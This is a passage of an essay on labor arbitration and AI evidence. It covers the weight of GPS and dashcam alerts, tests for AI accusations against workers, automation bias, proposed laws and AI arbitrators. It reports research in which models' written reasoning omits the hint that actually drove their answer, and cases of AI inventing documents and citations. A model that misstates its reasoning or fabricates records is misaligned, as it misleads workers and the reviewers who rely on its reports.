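The usual test for unequal treatment works poorly when an employer has checked only one worker's files. A union that claims selective enforcement normally has to show that managers knew about similar violations by other workers and let them go. Managers who never opened the other workers' files can truthfully say they didn't know. An arbitrator who accepts that answer without further questions lets the employer benefit from its narrow search.

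The size of the violation can resolve some of these disputes. Excess breaks of 74 to 169 minutes a day, as in Pyne's case, are unlikely to be typical of a whole workforce, and an arbitrator can see that they are serious without everyone's records. Comparing an employee with coworkers matters much more when the overruns are six or seven minutes, or when the alerts concern a rule that supervisors also ignore.

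An employer can protect itself by writing down why it opened a file, then reviewing the same dates and applying the same threshold for everyone doing the same job. It should also count the days that showed nothing wrong. Coquitlam's audit covered roughly 120 working days, but Coquitlam selected the 14 days it relied on, so their average is weak evidence of what happened during the rest of the period.

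The city extended its investigation to all five members of the tree crew and dismissed every one, which weakened any argument that it had singled out Pyne. But a crew is a small comparison group, and its members sometimes ran together, so they may have picked up the habit from one another. A union testing whether the city enforced its break rules evenly would ask for another department's GPS records for the same six months.

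## What the awards imply for AI systems that accuse or judge people

In Coquitlam, people did all the work of getting from the GPS log to the dismissal. They chose which days to compare, looked up where the tree crew had jobs, interviewed Pyne and decided what his stops meant. An employer can now give much of that work to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The employer can load six months of GPS data, timesheets and work orders and ask who has been stealing time, and the model will name people and write out reasons.

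No published award seems to have dealt yet with an AI system's report accusing or judging a worker. In November 2025 Lancaster House (2025), a Canadian labor-law publisher, ran a webinar on which arguments about algorithmic management arbitrators would find most compelling, which suggests that lawyers were still unsure. Awards about simpler machines indicate what an employer would have to present: the underlying record, a method the union can test, independent support, proof that the worker had a chance to answer, and a person who can explain the decision. Each of these is harder to provide, or at least different, with learned models, which derive their rules from examples rather than from a programmer.

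### Opinions about records

A GPS reading is a measurement, but a model's finding that a driver "probably falsified" a timesheet is an opinion about other records, much like an outside investigator's. The employer has to produce the timesheet and the tracking data. The arbitrator can then compare them herself, and the model's opinion adds little. If the employer has lost them, nobody can check the opinion.

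Language models also sometimes describe documents that don't exist, such as a customer complaint that nobody made. A tracking unit can't make that kind of error, though it can record a van on the wrong street. Before a manager confronts a worker with a model's report, somebody has to trace each factual statement in it to a page in the file.

AI dashcams and similar classifiers often attach a confidence score to an alert. A score of 0.85 can be read as an 85 percent chance that the alert is right only if somebody has checked that about 85 percent of alerts with similar scores were correct. Suppose a fleet's software gave 300 alerts a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and people who watched the clips confirmed 180. An alert in that range is then right 60 percent of the time, which is still more likely than not. But that figure is an average, and if 150 of the alerts came at night and 100 of those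 were false, a night driver's alert is right only a third of the time.

### Running the accusation again

An engineer can test a time study by timing the job again. Similarly, a model can be tested by giving it the same file again to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. It may not, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If twenty runs produce twelve accusations and eight clearances, the single report that the manager received was little better than a coin toss, however confidently it was worded. Twenty accusations out of twenty would show that the model is consistent but not that it is right, since a badly drawn GPS zone also gives consistent results.

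A tester can also change details that should not matter, such as the worker's name or the order of the documents. Varying the wording of the request is also useful, because a manager who asks for "evidence that he stole time" may get a different report from one who asks why two records disagree.

This test works on a model but not on a human investigator, because a model can start each run with no memory of the last one. Purolator's managers could not have forgotten that the sorter's story about lining up for water was false and then interviewed him afresh.

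The test needs the same model, but vendors regularly update and retire the models they rent out over the internet. Pyne waited about 14 months from the first complaint to his award, and Plummer, the Toronto track patroller, waited more than five years from his dismissal. An employer that plans to rely on a model's finding could use a model whose files it can download and keep, or run the repeated tests at the time and save the results. If it did neither, an arbitrator would have good reason to give the finding no weight, since nobody could reproduce it.

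### When the stated reasons are not the cause

A model's written reasons make its report look like the work of a careful investigator. They may not describe what produced the finding.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what led to their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an accurate account of its reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the other cases, the written reasoning gave different grounds for the new answer.

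In a discipline file, the hint might be a supervisor's note that the worker "has always been trouble." A model could find against the worker because of the note, then explain its finding only by citing timestamps.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates without planted hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both questions and justified it plausibly each time. This happened with 13 percent of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

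The test with hints is more worrying for discipline cases, because a file that managers assemble about someone they suspect is full of hints. Developers have since replaced all these models, but a newer model that gets more answers right can still give a wrong account of how it reached them.

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Arbitrators already check a manager's stated reasons against the timing of the discipline and the treatment of co-workers. With a model, the union can ask for a more direct test, which is to delete the supervisor's note, run the file again, and see whether the result changes.

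The reasons a model gives are still useful as a list of claims to check. If the report puts the van at the worker's house from 1:10 to 2:00 p.m., the GPS data will confirm or refute that, and a confirmed stop counts as evidence regardless of why the model mentioned it.

### A second model is a weak witness

An employer might ask a second model to check the first and offer their agreement as corroboration. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

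A second model that reads the same timesheet adds no new observation, whereas Pyne's running app and the airport gates in the ramp worker's case each recorded something new. Software can turn one alert into an incident report, a summary for human resources and a draft dismissal letter, which makes the file look like more evidence than the single observation it contains.

### Who hears the answer

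Amazon's Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars through an app, show what can happen when software handles the appeal as well as the accusation. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, describes drivers who lost their accounts after the app rejected their selfies. They had ten days to appeal, could not work in the meantime, and reported that bots handled their appeals. The next step was arbitration, typically with a $200 filing fee. Bajgiran's article relies on drivers' posts and press reports, and Amazon may have changed the process since.

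Software that asks workers for their explanation could still have done better than some of the human employers in these awards. Cavendish Manor never asked its dietary aide about her timesheet, and a program that asked her and read her supervisor's text messages would probably have cleared her in minutes. The Purolator sorter's case would have been harder for such a program, because he was too embarrassed to tell his managers more about his bowels, and a worker may be even less willing to type such details into a company system.

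Bajgiran argues that people should remain legally accountable for the result of an automated recommendation to dismiss, and should "look behind" it by asking whether the data is biased and whether the cause was outside the worker's control. Labor arbitration already comes close to requiring this. The Toronto Transit Commission sent the supervisor who had signed Plummer's dismissal letter to explain it. If a model drafts a dismissal letter, the union's lawyer will ask the manager who signed it what she did before signing.

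### Review and signature

Human review would often add little to an AI system's accusation. In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simulated aircraft with a computerized aid that was usually right. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that their instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65 percent of the time.

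Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. All of them could examine the scan themselves, just as a manager can watch the clip.

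Requiring a human reviewer doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. If the software is better than the manager at spotting phones in video, her corrections may add errors. The stronger argument for review in discipline cases is that she can check things the software wasn't set up to check, such as whether a foreman had allowed the practice.

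California's new privacy rules on automated decisions give a useful definition of real human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who sees only a label and a name has no other information to analyze, and one whose boss questions every rejected alert may lack real authority over the decision.

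An employer can also test how carefully a reviewer checks alerts by slipping known false ones into her queue. If she rejects only six of 20 in a month, she is passing 70 percent of false alerts, and her approval of a genuine system alert proves little. The employer can check how long she spends on each alert too. Forty approvals in an hour allow an average of 90 seconds each, which is ample for a ten-second clip but far too little for a month of timesheets.

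Having the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the software's answer should help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that steps like this reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, though participants least liked the versions that worked best. Managers with many cases to review would probably dislike them too. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and warned that a review requirement can make a poor system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the reviewer.

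### Which laws apply

No US rule of evidence yet deals specifically with AI output. The best-known proposal is Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The version published for comment in August 2025, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required judges to apply Rule 702's reliability test for human experts to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It exempted basic scientific instruments.

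The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" in its draft rule was too broad. In May the committee recommended no action for now and wrote a narrower version limited to artificial intelligence. Under that version, the side offering AI output would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The committee was worried about witnesses who merely "pressed the button," and noted that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

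The committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a mini-conference with technical experts on October 15. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

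The rule would not bind labor arbitrators, though those who like to follow the federal rules could borrow its questions. It would not cover many alerts, because it applies only where a human witness would need to be an expert to say the same thing. Anyone who saw a driver holding a phone could testify to it, so the rule would not cover that kind of alert. It is more likely to cover a fatigue score or a "risk rating."

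Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy statute has required a business that makes a decision about someone "exclusively" by automated processing to tell them so, no later than when it announces the decision. On request, the business must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to a staff member who is able to review the decision. Quebec's labor code lets arbitrators apply any statute they need to decide a grievance, so a union can raise a breach in arbitration. Federally regulated employers mostly fall under the federal privacy law instead.

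The word "exclusively" makes the rule easy for employers to avoid, since a manager who glances at the output arguably takes the decision outside it. An employer that asks the model for its reasons and passes them on may be providing an explanation that Chen and colleagues' results give grounds to doubt.

Two bills in the US Congress are named the No Robot Bosses Act. On December 3, 2025, Representative Bonamici and two colleagues introduced the House version, which would cover employers with 11 or more employees, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *No Robot Bosses Act*, it would mainly require employers to test for bias, have a person corroborate the software's output, explain a decision within seven days, and allow an appeal to a person. LegiScan's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) shows that the Senate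 version went to committee on June 18, 2026, with no action since. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January.

HR Dive reported that California's Governor Newsom vetoed a first bill on employers' automated systems in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on even innocuous tools. The legislature then passed a second, SB 947. It would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone and would require human verification when such a system assists, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Workers could also ask for the data behind the decision. Forkast (2026) reports votes of 28 to 10 and 53 to 14 and a September 30 deadline for the governor to act. Unions and employers should check whether the bill became law before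 relying on these terms.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when AI is used in decisions about discipline or discharge, and has barred discriminatory uses. Such laws are easiest to use in a US grievance when the collective agreement requires compliance with the law. Otherwise, arbitrators disagree about how far to apply them, and the worker may have to go to a state agency or a court.

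### An AI arbitrator for contract disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which also supplies labor arbitrators, has gone further than any employer in these awards. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. It trained the system on its own construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*. The AAA has since opened the system to commercial cases of the same kind.

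Both sides have to opt in. They upload their arguments and documents, the software summarizes the material, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then analyzes the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator edits and signs. Filing costs $2,500, including the arbitrator's pay.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalizes, though the AAA says the software "does not make case decisions on its own." The AI also selects the arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The award is due five business days after the parties' feedback period ends. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed, and the mammography study is a reason to want to know.

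Supporters have a good case on speed and cost. The AAA claims savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and at least 35 percent in cost for its AI arbitrator. These figures are provisional, since Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026. Akin Gump's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* gives the AAA's projection as 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. That projection assumes that parties file early, because if they all used their full time under the rules, the deadlines would add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the feedback period.

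Even modest savings of time or money would matter in labor cases. PG&E's gas worker was out for nearly two years before Hoh reinstated her, and its line foreman was out for almost four and a half. A union may drop a grievance over a one-day suspension because the arbitrator would cost far more than the day's pay. A cheap ruling based on documents alone could suit that grievance, or a dispute over whether the employer counted attendance points correctly.

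The other attraction of using a single model for every case is consistency. Its decisions should vary less than those of a series of human arbitrators, provided it gives stable answers when rerun. But it would also repeat patterns in the awards it learned from. If those awards favor workers who apologize, as the six time cases seemed to, the model could learn to count denial against a worker, even one whose tracker was wrong.

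Most dismissal hearings would not fit the AAA's process, because they depend on witnesses, and Quinn Emanuel reports that skeptics doubt software can judge credibility. Arbitrators often decide whom to believe by comparing testimony with records, as Dailleboust did with the empty checkouts at Metro and Reilly did with the missing turnstile swipes in Philadelphia. A model could make the same comparisons, so the human advantage is smaller than many people assume. But a model would be less able to notice that nobody had asked the right question, and under the AAA's rules it can consider only what the parties submit.

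### Arbitrators who use AI themselves

Labor arbitrators have been slow to adopt AI. The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025) surveyed 219 of its members in late 2024 and found little use of AI, a lot of ethical concern, and some interest in summarization tools. By its May 2026 meeting, the Academy was offering a hands-on "AI Lab."

The National Academy of Arbitrators' Advisory Opinion No. 28, ethics guidance dated March 28, 2026, treats an AI tool as an assistant, so an arbitrator may not delegate any decision-making to it unless both parties consent. The opinion says decision-making "starts with fact finding," which includes judging credibility and weight. Arbitrators must tell the parties if they use generative AI to summarize evidence, do research or draft an award, but they need not disclose spell-checking. They must also check the AI's output for invented or missing material and for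 bias, and keep case documents out of tools that might expose them.

The opinion supports its warning with a Stanford study in which legal research tools gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 43 percent of the time. The study tested 2024 systems, so current tools probably do so less often, but a single invented precedent is enough to spoil an award.

AI summaries are hard to classify because the opinion lists summarizing a transcript among the uses that an arbitrator must disclose, but also treats any step that helps the arbitrator formulate a decision as decision-making. Summarizing a nine-day hearing means choosing what to leave out, which is close to deciding what matters. If a model had summarized the Cornwall bus hearing, it might have reduced Levert's admission that he couldn't see who started the head-butt to "Levert identified the operator." The safer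 course is the one in the opinion's examples, where the arbitrator reviews and summarizes the record first and then uses AI to look for inconsistencies.

In the Miami-Dade Bar's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Labor Arbitration*, arbitrator Mark Berkowitz doubts that an arbitrator may hand the central decision to AI at all, because the parties bargained for the arbitrator's own discretion. He warns that a court could vacate an award made that way.

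On April 22, 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award about a health-care contract. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to the extracts in Barry Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026), every authority that the arbitrator relied on in his own reasoning was invented, and the citations led to unrelated decisions. The side defending the award argued that nobody could establish AI use without an expert. The court applied the balance of probabilities and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result.

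The inference resembles those that arbitrators draw from logs, and it has a similar gap. Invented citations prove that the arbitrator didn't check them. They are weaker proof that software chose the winner, since a person can reach a decision alone and then have a model write the reasons. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect heavy reliance on AI without such errors. Usually nobody could, so the duty to disclose depends largely on arbitrators' honesty.

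The court did not ban AI, and it left open whether an award with the same defect could survive a different standard of review, such as the reasonableness test for grievance awards. US courts have given even less guidance. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party claimed that an arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI, but a federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

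### The bargain for a person's judgment

In *Warrior & Gulf*, another of the three 1960 Steelworkers decisions, the US Supreme Court wrote that parties choose a labor arbitrator partly because of their "trust in his personal judgment." An arbitrator who has a model write the award without the parties' knowledge breaks that trust even if the award is correct, just as one who secretly had a talented law student write it would.

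If both sides agree, the objection is much weaker. Arbitration rests on contract, and a union and employer could write a clause that sends short suspensions to a model, with a right to a human hearing afterwards. The clause would need to name the model version, let each side rerun the case, and show both the draft award. It should also require that the draft award and the employer's report come from different models that don't make the same mistakes. Otherwise, the award can repeat the report's errors against the worker.

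It is harder to justify letting a model decide dismissals. Foy had to decide whether Pyne's apology was sincere and whether the city could trust Pyne to work alone again. A model can produce a sensible paragraph on both points. But both sides choose an arbitrator like Foy knowing he will want to be chosen again, so he has reason to take the loser's argument seriously and explain his decision. A model doesn't depend on both sides in this way, and its vendor has an interest in satisfying the customer who pays for it.

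### Where nobody contests the data

These awards come from workplaces with a union, a contract and somebody paid to question the evidence. The ramp worker's union tested the time clocks, and the union in the TELUS case hired an expert. The PG&E foreman got his job back largely because his union had negotiated limits on location data years earlier. Karlee Besse, the accountant at Reach CPA, had no union and represented herself, and most US workers would be in her position.

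Arbitration is also designed for individual cases. An arbitrator sees an accusation only if the worker contests it and the union pays to arbitrate it, and never sees the many alerts that ended in a talk with a supervisor, a lower rating or a resignation. If a dashcam model mistakes travel mugs for phones, it will do so in every fleet that uses it. An award that reinstates one driver doesn't oblige the vendor to fix the model or any other employer to stop using it.
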